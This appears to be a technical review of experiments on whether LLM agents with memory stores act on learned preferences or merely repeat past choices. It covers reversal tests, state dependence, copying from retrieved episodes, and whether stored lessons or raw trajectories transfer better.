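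After an order from Birch, the valuing agent returns to Alder 82% of the time, while the repeating agent stays with Birch 82% of the time. Runs of Birch orders therefore average 1.2 orders for the valuing agent and 5.5 for the repeating one, while runs of Alder orders average 5.5 for both. A simple check is to dictate one order from Birch and observe the next order. The agent should choose again before it learns how the Birch delivery went, because the result could change its values.

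Once the program has cleared the prompt, the model can learn about its previous action only from a retrieved entry. The retriever usually returns several entries, so the agent may copy the most common action instead of the latest one. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) looked for this kind of copying in Gemma 2, a family of small open models from 2024. They used a bandit task, in which a player chooses repeatedly between options with unknown rewards. They generated random histories with ten options, repeated the last action up to a hundred times, and asked the model for its next choice. The 2-billion-parameter model chose the most frequent action 96% of the time, regardless of its reward. The 27-billion-parameter model did so 14% of the time and tended to choose the action with the highest reward so far. Because the repeated action was also the most recent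 one, the experiment doesn't show whether the small model was copying the most frequent action or the latest. A memory experiment could separate these two effects by shuffling the retrieved entries.

### Reversing the payoffs

In a payoff-reversal test, the experimenter waits until the agent tends to choose Alder, then makes Alder late and Birch punctual without announcing the change. Once the valuing agent has learned this, βΔq is −1.5 and it chooses Alder only 18% of the time. The repeating agent still has an 82% chance of choosing Alder again after an Alder order.

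The timing of the test matters, because values take time to change. A common model of learning updates the value of an option after each outcome:

new value = old value + A(r − old value).

Here r is 1 for an on-time delivery and 0 for a late one, and the learning rate A sets how far each delivery moves the value. The table gives percentages calculated from average outcomes, assuming that A is 0.15, that Alder and Birch swap their on-time rates, and that the agent sees a delivery from each supplier in every episode.

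| Episodes since the reversal | Valuing agent orders from Alder | Repeating agent orders from Alder | Repeating agent orders from Alder if its last order was from Alder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82 | 82 | 82 |
| 5 | 46 | 53 | 82 |
| 10 | 29 | 50 | 82 |
| 20 | 20 | 50 | 82 |

After five episodes, the two agents order from Alder about equally often. The valuing agent is partway through switching away from Alder because of the late deliveries, while the repeating agent has drifted to Birch by chance. An experimenter who looked only at Alder's share of orders might conclude that both were responding to the late deliveries. The experimenter could identify the repeating agent by measuring the share of Alder orders that are followed by another Alder order.

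A poorly designed reversal can also make a valuing agent look like a repeating one. If the agent orders only from Alder, it never finds out that Birch has improved. The experimenter should therefore require some orders from each supplier, or report both suppliers' deliveries regardless of which one the agent chose. The experimenter should also check the log to confirm that the new outcomes reached the store and that the retriever returned them. If the agent never reads about the late deliveries, its memory has failed, and its choices provide little evidence about habit.

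Passing the test doesn't establish a lasting preference, either. An agent that always follows the latest outcome, as the models Horowitz and Plonsky tested mostly did, would reverse its choice after a single late delivery and so pass. The conflict test, which sets many old records against a few new ones, can identify such an agent.

A reversal can also test carry-over. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) describes a text-based task in which a hidden context determines the correct response to each of several items, and a change of context reverses all the responses. An agent that has memorised each response separately must relearn them one by one, whereas an agent that understands the structure can change all its answers after one failure, even for items it hasn't yet retried. If the purchasing agent's gaskets arrive late because Alder's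 depot has closed, that should affect its next order for bearings too. A habit of repeating the last order for bearings would not produce that change.

The closest test on working agents is *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026). The agents handled scheduling requests with three groups of interchangeable tools, only one of which worked at a time. Group A worked for the first fifteen turns and group B for the next twenty-five. Ye then saved each session and resumed it in three versions. In one, B kept working; in another, A started working again; and in the third, C worked for the first time. The agents received no warning, but failed calls returned a failure message. The table shows the percentage of turns completed after the sessions resumed, from sixteen runs per model.

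| Model | B still works | A works again | C works for the first time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100 | 99 | 60 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94 | 75 | 66 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80 | 74 | 39 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98 | 100 | 87 |

The version in which B kept working is an essential control. Gemini completed only 80% of its turns in that version, so most of its failures after the return to A could have happened without the change.

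MiMo had trouble when C replaced B but not when A did, whereas a bias towards the last action would have caused equal trouble in both cases. After a failure, MiMo could return to something that had worked earlier in the session, but it was much worse at adopting something with no record of success. An agent that copies successful actions from its history would show the same pattern. A reversal between two familiar suppliers may therefore be too easy a test, and the experimenter should also try a change that favours a supplier the agent has never used successfully.

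GPT-5.5's results show a limit of the choice rule, which assumes one choice at a time. When C was the working group, GPT-5.5 completed most turns even though only about a quarter of its calls went to C, because it also called the other groups. Ye therefore recommends reporting completion separately from the share of calls. Ye also notes that returning to a group that has stopped working counts as perseveration only if the agent had first settled on it.

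Two of the models adapted much better when Ye told the agents to reuse the most recently successful tool and to switch groups after a failure. Ye scored adaptation by multiplying together the shares of calls that went to the working group after each change. GPT-5.5's average score rose from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek's from 0.38 to 0.74, while MiMo's and Gemini's hardly changed. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek were therefore able to adapt, even though they did so poorly without the instruction. The agents kept their whole session in the prompt and had no memory store, so the experiment concerns repetition from recent context. The same branching design would work with a cleared prompt and a saved memory store.

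### Small leads that become fixed choices

An agent can develop a strong tendency to choose one option even when the other is equally good. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* tested models on two options, X and Y, that each gave a reward 25% of the time. Each model did 200 runs of 100 choices at each setting. At the least random setting, models chose the same option at least 80 times in 90 to 97% of runs. After an unrewarded choice, GPT-4.1 switched 9% of the time, and DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 each switched 3% of the time.

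The models initially tended to choose X, and early rewards often made that tendency persist. The researchers attribute the tendency to X's position, but X was always listed first, so the letter itself could also have caused it. Swapping the labels and the order separately would show which did. For a purchasing agent, a similar tendency might come from alphabetical order, which puts Alder before Birch on every list.

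The researchers then fitted the learning equation above and a choice rule with a precision parameter but no repetition bias. They estimated learning rates between 0.09 and 0.22 and a precision of almost exactly 5, the maximum they allowed. They interpret this as slow learning combined with nearly deterministic choice, but acknowledge that a model with a repetition term might give a different answer.

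A rough calculation suggests that it would. An option that is rewarded a quarter of the time has a learned value of around 0.25. Even if the other option has a value of 0, a precision of 5 gives βΔq = 1.25, or a 78% chance of staying. The models stayed after 91 to 97% of losses. A precision of about 14 would account for a 97% rate, but so would a precision of 5 with a repetition bias of about 2.2.

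The two accounts predict different behavior during a losing streak, because the value of the chosen option falls while the repetition bias stays the same. With a learning rate of 0.15, ten losses in a row would lower the chance of choosing the same option again to about 67% on the high-precision account and 92% on the repetition account. Most runs of a hundred choices at these odds would contain such a streak, so the existing data could probably show which account fits better.

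### Why past choices predict later ones

Economists have a similar problem with employment records. People who worked last year are more likely to work this year, and Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, distinguishes two reasons. In true state dependence, working changes something that affects later choices, such as a person's skills, wages or preferences. In spurious state dependence, people differ in lasting ways that aren't in the data, and past work only identifies those who were always more likely to work. Marketing economists later applied the distinction to consumer inertia. A shopper may keep buying a brand because buying it made her more likely to buy it again, or because she liked it all along.

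The same confusion can make agents appear to have a repetition bias when none of them does. Suppose fifty purchasing agents choose Alder 80% of the time because of their personas, fifty choose Birch 80% of the time, and no agent's last order affects its next one. In the pooled records, an agent's next order is for Alder 68% of the time after an Alder order, but only 32% of the time after a Birch order. Fitting a single choice rule to all the agents gives b ≈ 0.75, although the true value for every agent is 0.

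The remedy is to estimate a separate baseline tendency for each agent, which requires a fairly long record from each. In data on married women, Heckman found that estimates without a proper correction greatly overstated the effect of past employment. After the correction, some effect remained for women past their childbearing years, but it was weak for younger women.

Heckman illustrates the distinction with urns from which people draw red and black balls. In spurious dependence, people have different urns whose contents never change. In true dependence, everyone starts with identical urns, but drawing a red ball adds more red balls. A frozen memory store is like an urn with fixed contents because the agent's choices can't alter it, while a writable store is like an urn that changes because each order from Alder can add another entry about Alder.

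A writable store can therefore produce apparent preferences through random copying alone. Suppose the store begins with one entry for each supplier. For every order, the agent retrieves one entry at random and copies its supplier, and the memory writer then adds a matching entry. This process is called a Pólya urn. Alder's share of an agent's orders eventually settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%. A hundred identical agents would end up with a hundred different, stable "preferences", even though no delivery had affected any of their choices.

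Finding true state dependence is only a first step, because it can come from either learning that Alder is punctual or copying earlier orders. Xie (2026), in *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?*, relates this distinction to an old contrast in psychology between the law of effect, by which reward makes an action more likely, and the law of exercise, by which performing an action makes it more likely.

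Predicting an agent's choices accurately isn't enough to tell whether they come from a preference or a habit of repeating past choices. Xie simulated players in a four-option bandit whose payoffs drifted over time. In one condition, the players followed learned rewards with some random error and had no tendency to repeat choices. Xie fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3.1 70B to predict the players' next choices from their past choices and rewards, and another copy to predict them from past choices alone. The geometric mean of the probabilities given to the actual choices was about 68% with rewards and 62% without them, compared with 25% for guessing. Past choices alone helped predict the next ones because past rewards had influenced them.

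*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) gives a simpler example, a model that repeats the previous choice with a fixed probability. It predicted choices reasonably well in a task with several payoff reversals because most choices in such a task repeat the one before. But the model ignores rewards, so it cannot respond to a reversal when it generates its own choices. A fitted model of an agent should therefore have to generate a whole sequence of choices and switch its preferred option when the agent does.

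Removing information from the predictor can also mislead. When Xie replaced each player's rewards with another player's, the average log loss of the fine-tuned Llama rose by 0.19, while that of the rule that had actually generated the choices rose by 2.07. The predictor alone would have made rewards seem far less important than they were. An experimenter should change what the agent itself reads, for example by permuting the recorded outcomes in its store.

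### Fitting preferences and repetition together

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) includes the repetition bias in a larger model of choice. The study tested Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B in three social dilemmas. In the first, contributing to a public good lowers the contributor's own payoff but benefits the partner. In the second, the players must contribute enough to avoid the risk of a shared loss. In the third, they draw on a common resource that they can exhaust. Each game started with a fresh context and lasted one to five rounds against a scripted partner. The prompt included the partner's rule.

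The fitted value of an outcome was

U = [θ_m((1 − θ_a)X + θ_aY) − θ_eq|X − Y| + θ_envE] / 10,

where X is the agent's own payoff, Y is its partner's, and E is the effect on the environment. The weights measure concern for money (θ_m), the share of that concern that goes to the partner (θ_a), dislike of unequal payoffs (θ_eq) and concern for the environment (θ_env). The sizes of θ_m, θ_eq and θ_env must add up to 1. Without such a constraint, doubling all three and halving β would leave every choice probability unchanged, and the data could not separate strong preferences from precise choice.

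The value of an action, q, is the expected gain in U from taking it. Besides β and b, the behavioural part of the model includes a discount on future gains, a probability of looking only one round ahead, and a probability of choosing at random. Fitting all these parameters together with the weights reduces the risk of mistaking poor planning or repetition for selfishness.

Abels and colleagues wrote 24 persona profiles with different combinations of concerns, and also ran the models without a persona. They compared the models' play in the games with their answers to fifteen sets of choice tasks, most of them established instruments. In these tasks, a model might divide tokens between itself and another person, or give up tokens for an environmental cause. Without a persona, all three models' choices in the tasks gave the other person's payoff about as much weight as their own, but their play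 in the games gave it almost none. The task answers also underpredicted how much the models would earn for themselves in the final round, when planning ahead no longer mattered.

When Abels and colleagues took a model fitted to play in one game and applied it to another without refitting, it usually predicted the chosen action at least as accurately as a near-perfect planner given the persona's intended preferences. Preferences estimated separately in different games also tended to agree across personas, though the estimates still varied by game. For the persona that cared only about the environment, the average estimate of θ_env was 0.88 in the public-goods game and 0.99 in the shared-risk game, but 0.42 in the common-resource game.

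The study provides less evidence about repetition itself. The joint model predicted held-out scenarios significantly better than a model that kept the intended preferences and refitted only the behavioural part, on all six measures in every game. But Abels and colleagues don't report the fitted values of b, and none of their comparisons removes b alone, so its contribution to the improvement is unknown. Short games also provide little evidence about repetition, since an agent can repeat itself at most four times in five rounds and never in a one-round game.

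The tested preferences came from personas, and every prompt in a persona condition included one. Agreement between games may therefore show only that a model follows the same instruction in different settings. In Heckman's terms, the persona is a stable difference between choosers. No experience carried over between games, so the study provides no evidence about preferences formed through memory.

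The method could be extended to them by replacing the persona with a frozen memory store and using the rule

p(a) ∝ exp(β[q₀(a) + m(a)] + bR(a) + fF(a)).

The built-in value q₀ comes from running the same model with an empty store, and m is the change in value due to the stored outcomes. F(a) is the share of retrieved entries in which the agent took action a, so f measures the tendency to copy the most common action. If the punctual supplier is also the one the agent used most, m and F rise together and the fit can't separate their effects. Reversing the recorded outcomes in some of the stores would make that possible.

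The strongest check would again be a choice between two unfamiliar suppliers. R and F are zero for both, so any preference that stored experience adds must come from m. A model fitted to the old choices should predict how strong that preference is.

### Stating a preference and acting on it

An agent can state a preference and fail to act on it, so asking which supplier it prefers is not enough, though it would be much easier. Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026) measured this gap for users' preferences in *Know It, Act on It*. They gave sixteen systems, including models that read the full history and agents with memory stores, conversations containing 1,000 preferences of simulated users. They then tested each preference twice, in separate sessions. The "Know" test asked about it directly, as in "Do I have any seasonal allergies?" The "Act" test was a task where the preference mattered but wasn't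 mentioned, such as planning a spring picnic for someone with a pollen allergy. An LLM judge decided whether the answer to this task took better account of the preference than an answer from the same model without memory.

Even the best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the full history in its prompt, acted on only about two-thirds of the preferences it had remembered, averaged across those that users stated outright, mentioned in passing or implied. Clear statements helped, with Gemini 3.1 Flash acting on 72% of the remembered preferences that users had stated outright, compared with 57% overall. GPT-4o mini acted on 16% when it read the full history and on 55% when Mem0 supplied the memories, so the form in which a model receives a preference can greatly affect whether the model acts on it.

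To find out where the agent failed, Feng and colleagues examined the 722 cases in which the Mem0 agent passed the Know test but failed the Act test. Adding the original conversation to the prompt fixed 31% of them. In another 53%, the agent succeeded only when the prompt stated the preference in a plain sentence. In the remaining 16%, it failed even then. Failures in the first group can arise because a direct question is also a good search query. A retriever may find an allergy when someone asks about allergies but miss it when someone asks about picnics.

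A model's choice can also contradict its reasoning within a single answer. Schmied and colleagues found that 87% of their models' written rationales in a bandit task were correct. Yet 64% of the time after a correct rationale, the models chose the option with the highest reward so far instead of what the rationale called for.

The prompt additions that Feng and colleagues used would also work for testing an agent's own preferences. If the purchasing agent says it prefers Alder but orders from Birch, the experimenter can add Alder's delivery records to the prompt and repeat the order, then add a sentence saying Alder has been the more reliable supplier. An agent that still orders from Birch after that can report a preference for Alder, but that preference isn't guiding what it buys.

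## Testing whether past episodes become a reusable strategy

A choice between two unfamiliar suppliers tests whether a single preference carries over. An agent might also learn something broader from its episodes, such as a way of judging any supplier. For experimental purposes, this counts as a strategy if the stored episodes improve the agent's choices on new tasks with the same structure but a different surface. The structure is whatever determines the right choice, and the surface is everything else a retriever or model might match on, including names, products, wording and format.

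### A test with four kinds of task

Suppose that in the purchasing agent's simulated world, suppliers that quote a range of delivery dates deliver within it, while suppliers that promise an exact day are often late. The agent's history covers a dozen suppliers, which is enough to distinguish this rule from facts about any one supplier. However, the agent has bought bearings only from Alder, which quotes a range, and Birch, which promises an exact day. The experimenter freezes the memory store and gives the agent four kinds of task.

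| Kind of task | Example | Right choice | Copying predicts | A strategy predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same structure, same surface | Urgent bearings; Alder quotes a range and Birch promises a day | Alder | Better | Better |
| Structure only | Urgent translation; one unfamiliar agency quotes a range and another promises a day | The one that quotes a range | No change | Better |
| Surface only | Bearings with no deadline; Birch is cheaper | Birch | Worse | No change |
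| Neither | An ambiguous expense that could go under either of two budget headings | The correct heading | No change | No change |

The predictions compare the agent with a copy that has an empty store. If G is the gain in accuracy on one kind of task,

transfer = G(structure only) − G(neither)

cost of copying = G(neither) − G(surface only)

Subtracting the gain on unrelated tasks removes any benefit of having examples of any kind, such as the one Ferraz and colleagues found on easy household tasks. An agent with gains of 25, 3, −20 and 2 points, in the table's order, has a transfer of 1 point and a copying cost of 22. An agent with gains of 25, 18, 1 and 2 has a transfer of 16 and a copying cost of 1. Both gain 25 points on tasks that closely resemble the stored episodes, so those tasks alone can't distinguish them.

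The rule has to be one that the model would not guess. The copy without memory would probably already follow a rule like "pay more when an order is urgent", leaving memory nothing to add. The experimenter can also reverse an arbitrary rule in half the histories, so that exact promises are the reliable ones, and check that the agents' choices reverse too.

An agent can fail to apply a strategy because the retriever doesn't return the entries it needs. A retriever that ranks entries by similarity will find many for an order of bearings but perhaps none that help with a translation. When an agent fails on structure-only tasks, the experimenter should therefore repeat them with the relevant entries added by hand, as with a preference that disappears after a delay.

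### Following the nearest example

Much of the evidence that stored episodes influence later output comes from tasks that look alike on the surface. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied three agents that retrieve past tasks and their outputs. EHRAgent writes code to answer clinicians' questions about health records, AgentDriver predicts a car's path over the next few seconds, and a third agent classifies network traffic by type of attack. Most runs used GPT-4o mini.

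For each new task, Xiong and colleagues measured how similar it was to the retrieved task and how similar the agent's output was to the retrieved output. With EHRAgent, for instance, they compared the questions using text embeddings, which represent meaning as lists of numbers, and compared the code using a plagiarism detector. Output similarity rose with task similarity for all three agents, a pattern they call experience-following.

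The paper shows the relationship as curves of running averages and gives no correlation coefficient, so its strength is hard to judge. Both averages can rise as the memory store grows, and any two quantities that rise over the same period look correlated. Similar tasks also tend to have similar right answers, so even a model that ignored its memory would show some relationship. The AgentDriver results may not measure copying, because the appendix describes output similarity as a comparison between the predicted path and the correct one, which would measure accuracy.

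A second experiment gives better evidence that the stored outputs matter. Xiong and colleagues ran AgentDriver with the same retrieved examples but replaced the agent's past predictions with the correct paths. Performance differed immediately. When the program saved every prediction, or every prediction an LLM judge approved, the gap then widened as errors in old outputs led to errors in new ones, which the program also saved. Xiong and colleagues call this error propagation. When the program saved only predictions close to the correct path, the gap closed, and after about 2,000 tasks the agent did slightly better with its own predictions than with the correct paths.

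The rule for saving entries had a large effect on two of the three agents. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent got right.

| What the program added to the store | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | Traffic classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; it kept 100 to 180 starting examples | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every output | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Outputs that an LLM approved | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
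| Outputs that matched the known answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

It would be easy to read the bottom row as agents learning how to do their jobs, but copying alone could produce the same pattern. Let s be the share of new tasks that have a close match in the store, close enough that the right answer to one is right for the other. The agent copies whenever it finds a match and otherwise has accuracy a. If the store holds only correct answers, overall accuracy is

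p = s + (1 − s)a.

Suppose the agent copies a saved answer on the share s of tasks that have a match in memory, and answers the rest with accuracy a. If the program saves only correct answers, overall accuracy is s + (1 − s)a. With a at 30%, this rises from 37% to 65% as s grows from 10% to 50%. If the program saves every answer, a copied answer is right only as often as the agent is overall, so overall accuracy p satisfies p = sp + (1 − s)a. This gives p = a, so there is no gain however large the store becomes. The whole improvement therefore comes from saving only correct answers, and accuracy on tasks without a match stays at a.

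EHRAgent and AgentDriver did worse than this when the program saved everything, probably because their own mistakes diluted a good set of starting examples. The calculation means that a score that rises as the memory store fills is poor evidence of a strategy, though it doesn't prove that the agents only copied.

Deleting entries can produce a similar illusion. In the version of their paper published in 2026, Xiong and colleagues write that some "seemingly correct executions" have little value as examples or even mislead. One of their deletion rules removed any entry that the agent had used at least five times with poor average results. When results were judged against known answers, this rule raised EHRAgent's score from 38.9% to 42.7% and the traffic classifier's from 63.3% to 67.7%. When an LLM judged the results, the same rule lowered the traffic classifier's score from 60.7% to 53.1%.

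An agent with such a rule would respond to outcomes even if its model only copied from past records, because the rule would change which records were left to copy. If late deliveries caused the program to delete its records of Alder, the purchasing agent would switch to Birch. It could pass a payoff-reversal test this way and still have no strategy to apply to a different choice, such as one between two translation agencies.

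Xiong and colleagues also sorted EHRAgent's and AgentDriver's tasks into three clusters by similarity and presented one cluster after another. The agents performed about as well as they had with the tasks mixed. But they kept saving entries after each change of cluster, so they soon had similar entries to retrieve again. Freezing the memory store at each change would show how much entries from earlier clusters help with later ones.

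### When the surface matches but the answer has changed

Copying does the most damage when a new task looks like an old one but needs a different answer. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*, created this situation by changing software tools without notice. In one case, an agent schedules a meeting and lists the participants in a field called "attendees". The calendar service then renames the field "guests". If the agent uses the old name for the next meeting, the service accepts the request but stores a meeting with no participants.

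The experiment had six models and three conditions: the agent had done an earlier task with the current version of the tool, an earlier task with the other version, or no earlier task. When the documentation explained the tool fully, agents without experience succeeded 88 to 100% of the time, depending on the type of change and on where the agent could find out about it. Agents with out-of-date experience succeeded 26 to 49% of the time. The 49% comes from cases in which the tool's definition, already in the prompt, listed the new field or values, so about half of these attempts failed even though the agent had the information it needed.

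The figures look even worse when the documentation was incomplete. Agents succeeded 100% of the time with valid experience, 63% with none and 23% with out-of-date experience. But this condition is weaker evidence of copying, because the earlier task had included a rule, such as "priority 4 is the highest", and nothing in the prompt or the documentation contradicted it. Even an agent that understood the rule would have failed unless it checked the stored result.

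Agents with experience searched the documentation before acting in at most 6% of runs, whether or not their experience was valid. When the experience was out of date, having more of it lowered the success rate, from 46% after one earlier task to 33% after three and 26% after ten. Someone who watched only the runs with valid experience would see an agent that had become faster and more reliable, and might well conclude that it had a strategy.

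Agents can also copy useful procedures. Xu, Yin and colleagues replaced the agent's own earlier task with one they had written, in which the agent read back the stored result to check it. Agents given this history checked their next result 84% of the time, compared with 30% after their own earlier task, and their success with the changed tool rose from 46% to 88%. Checking results would help with almost any tool, so imitation produced something close to a strategy. But the final task was always the same kind as the earlier one. An experimenter could find out whether the habit transfers by putting the checking step in a calendar task and then testing the agent on a mail program.

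### Whether to store the record or the lesson

A distilled lesson seems the natural format for a strategy. "Suppliers that quote a range are punctual" applies to translation agencies, whereas the model has to work out the rule from a transcript about bearings. Some results support this. In the *Experience Rot* experiments, out-of-date experience lowered success by 53 percentage points relative to valid experience when it was in the conversation, and by 20 to 30 points when the agent had written it up as notes or a reusable script. Agents with notes also searched the documentation more often. Xu, Yin and colleagues did not test why, but they cite a similar finding by Hu, Long and Wang that abstract memories carry over to new tasks more reliably than detailed trajectories.

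A memory writer has to decide which details of an episode are superficial, and if it drops the wrong ones, the lesson no longer shows when it applies. "Use Alder for bearings" leaves out the reason for choosing Alder, and "choose suppliers that quote a range" leaves out that quoting a range matters only when there is a deadline.

*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that such losses accumulate. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, a method that distils routines from past sessions raised success from 20% without memory to 64% after eight examples, but success fell back to 20% after 128 examples. In ScienceWorld, the benefit peaked near the twentieth update and declined through the hundredth. One stored routine in WebShop made the agent keep clicking for the next page of results instead of buying, and deleting it raised the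 success rate.

Their most striking result uses puzzles from ARC-AGI, in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. GPT-5.4 solved nineteen of these puzzles without memory, then wrote and revised lessons from the correct solutions to the same puzzles. According to the abstract, it afterwards failed on 54% of them. But the body of the paper gives 54% as the remaining accuracy, and the plotted value is 52.6%, or ten of the nineteen, so the abstract seems to have reported the accuracy as the failure rate. Some drop was also likely on any repeat, because the model started from a perfect score.

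A larger version of the experiment, with ten complete runs on 33 puzzles, is more reliable.

| Memory | Mean accuracy | Puzzles solved in at least one of ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 33 |
| Lessons after one pass through the puzzles | 55.1% | 22 |
| Lessons after ten passes | 38.5% | 20 |

The right-hand column exaggerates the harm because the set contains only puzzles that the model could solve without memory, so the top row had to show a perfect score. But this selection can't explain the fall from 55.1% to 38.5%, since both figures come from agents with lessons. That fall is about three times the standard deviation between runs.

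The evidence in the store was correct throughout, so the rewriting is the likely cause. When GPT-5.4 wrote its lessons from all nineteen solutions in a single pass, it solved every puzzle, even after fifty rounds of rewriting them this way. When it updated the lessons after each puzzle, it solved 52.6% of them by the tenth round. On ALFWorld, updating in batches lowered performance by 17 to 38 percentage points compared with a single pass over the same trajectories.

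Zhang and colleagues then restricted what the memory writer could do during streamed updates on the ARC-AGI puzzles. Accuracy was 43.2% when it could rewrite old lessons, 64.0% when it could add and delete lessons but not edit them, and 70.0% when it could only add lessons and could not see the earlier ones. Keeping the raw trajectories gave 76.6%. In a preference experiment, repeated rewriting could change a lesson about Alder even if Alder's deliveries stayed the same, so the log should keep every version of a lesson.

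Performance also declined when stronger models managed their own memory. Zhang and colleagues gave four models a general-purpose coding agent and the largest available reasoning budget, and let them freely inspect, revise and delete entries over 400 steps. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Model | No memory | Best point | Step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
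| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 |

The best point is the highest of several noisy measurements, so some decline from it would be likely even if memory had stopped changing. Comparing the first and last columns avoids this problem and gives a more mixed result. At the end, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored ten points lower than without memory, GLM 5.2 scored the same, and Claude Sonnet 5 scored eight points higher. The paper describes all four as ending at or below their starting level, which is wrong for Claude Sonnet 5.

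### Why raw trajectories are a demanding baseline

Lessons may lose information that the original trajectories keep. Zhang and colleagues compared four methods of writing lessons with putting all the unedited trajectories in the prompt. They tested seven combinations of model and benchmark, using ALFWorld and AppWorld, where agents operate simulated phone and web apps. The full trajectories beat the best of the four methods in five of the seven combinations. For GPT-5.4 mini on ALFWorld, success was 54% with no memory, 85% with the best lessons and 90% with all the trajectories. The two exceptions were on AppWorld, where a method that builds up a playbook of lessons scored 76% against 73% for the trajectories with Qwen3.5-27B, and 74% against 66% with Claude Haiku 4.5.

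These results are a good reason to compare any distillation method with the records it started from, but they are less informative about strategy. The ALFWorld test tasks use the same commands and the same six task types as the stored episodes, so a model can do well by finding a similar trajectory and changing the object names. Raw trajectories may perform better because they are easier to copy from.

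Two further experiments in the same paper come closer to the four-way test, and the lessons did badly in both. In the first, the researchers repeatedly gave the memory writer puzzles that all needed the same strategy. Performance held steady on exact repeats of those puzzles but collapsed on simple variations that needed the same strategy. Copying would produce this pattern in the first two rows of the four-way table, even though the memory here consisted of lessons. In the second, lessons about picking up an object and putting it somewhere made an agent worse at tasks where it had to clean the object first. The two kinds of task look alike but need different actions, so the loss resembles the one that copying would produce on surface-only tasks.

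A store of abstract lessons can therefore be as tied to surface details as a store of transcripts. Whether an entry is worded as a general rule is weak evidence of how the agent will use it.

### How a mistaken lesson can come back

A bad lesson may also outlast its own deletion. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe a loop they call error reproduction. Suppose the purchasing agent's memory writer wrongly concludes that Birch cannot handle urgent orders. The agent then sends every urgent order to Alder, and the memory store fills with urgent orders that Alder completed. If someone deletes the lesson, the episodes it shaped remain. The next time the memory writer reads the records, it finds no urgent order that went to Birch and may draw the same conclusion again.

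Their remedy keeps only trajectories and outcomes. For each new task, the program retrieves relevant records and either shows them to the model directly or has an LLM write guidance for that one task. The program then discards the guidance. Wang and colleagues compared this design with more common ones on ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld, using three open models. Each agent went through ten rounds of fifty training tasks and was then tested on held-out tasks with its memory frozen. The table gives the average success rate over the nine combinations of model and benchmark.

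| What the agent kept | Success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.6% |
| Lessons only | 49.0% |
| Lessons and trajectories | 49.3% |
| Trajectories only | 53.5% |
| Trajectories only, with temporary guidance | 59.9% |

Lessons did worse than trajectories in seven of the nine combinations and beat them by about a point or less in the other two. Lessons were still much better than using neither. Adding trajectories to the lessons hardly helped, possibly because every design had the same limit on retrieved text, so each lesson in the prompt left less room for trajectories.

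The gap between the last two rows suggests that distillation is useful and that the problem comes from keeping the results. Wang and colleagues tested this more directly with two versions of their agent. Both wrote guidance for the current task, but one also stored it for later use. The version that discarded its guidance did better in all four settings. With Llama 4 Scout on ALFWorld, it succeeded 54.7% of the time, compared with 26.7% for the version that stored guidance. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, the gains from discarding were only 3.3 points on ALFWorld and 6.7 on WebShop. Each figure is an average over three seeds, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

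Temporary guidance has an advantage for transfer because the memory writer produces it after receiving the task and can select the relevant details. When the writer stores a lesson instead, it has to predict which future tasks the lesson will apply to.

Stored lessons could do harm simply by being retrieved again, so none of this establishes the loop. Wang and colleagues therefore traced each lesson back to any earlier lessons that had been in the prompt during the episodes it came from. They flagged a lesson as harmful if the success rate on held-out tasks was at least five percentage points lower when the lesson was retrieved than when it was not. In most of the six settings, lessons with a flagged ancestor were more likely to be flagged than lessons without one, by as much as 55 percentage points.

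This evidence is correlational, as the paper acknowledges. Hard tasks would produce the same pattern, because the agent would retrieve the same group of lessons, generate new lessons on the same subject and fail regardless of the advice in them. The paper also doesn't report how many lessons were in each group, so the 55-point gap could be based on only a few.

A controlled test covered only the first step, whether a bad lesson leads to a bad episode. Qwen3-Coder-Next attempted thirty AppWorld tasks and succeeded on 23% with no lessons, 40% with correct ones and 20% with deliberately wrong ones. Correct lessons clearly did better than wrong ones in this small sample, but wrong lessons did worse than none by only about one task, which is too small a difference to distinguish from chance.

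A fairly simple experiment could test the whole loop. The experimenter plants a false lesson about Birch in half of a group of identical agents, lets them all work for some weeks, and then deletes every lesson. A fresh memory writer writes new lessons from each agent's remaining trajectories. If the false claim returns more often in the agents that once had it, the episodes must have carried it. The experimenter could then require a few urgent orders from Birch in some of the histories, to test whether the claim returned because the agents lacked evidence from such orders.

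### When reflections beat trajectories

Agents trained to write and use reflections show the opposite result. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with a method called LaMer. The model gets up to three attempts at a task and writes a reflection after each failed attempt. LaMer uses the reward from the next attempt to train the reflection as well as the actions. The paper compares agents trained with different memory contents between attempts. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved within three attempts.

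| Memory between attempts | Sokoban | MineSweeper | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectories only | 34.8 | 69.5 | 89.3 |
| Reflections only | 56.4 | 80.5 | 92.8 |
| Both | 55.9 | 74.4 | 89.1 |

Reflections alone were best in all three environments, and in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle game, they beat trajectories by more than twenty points. Jiang and colleagues suggest that reflections give the model shorter and more focused guidance.

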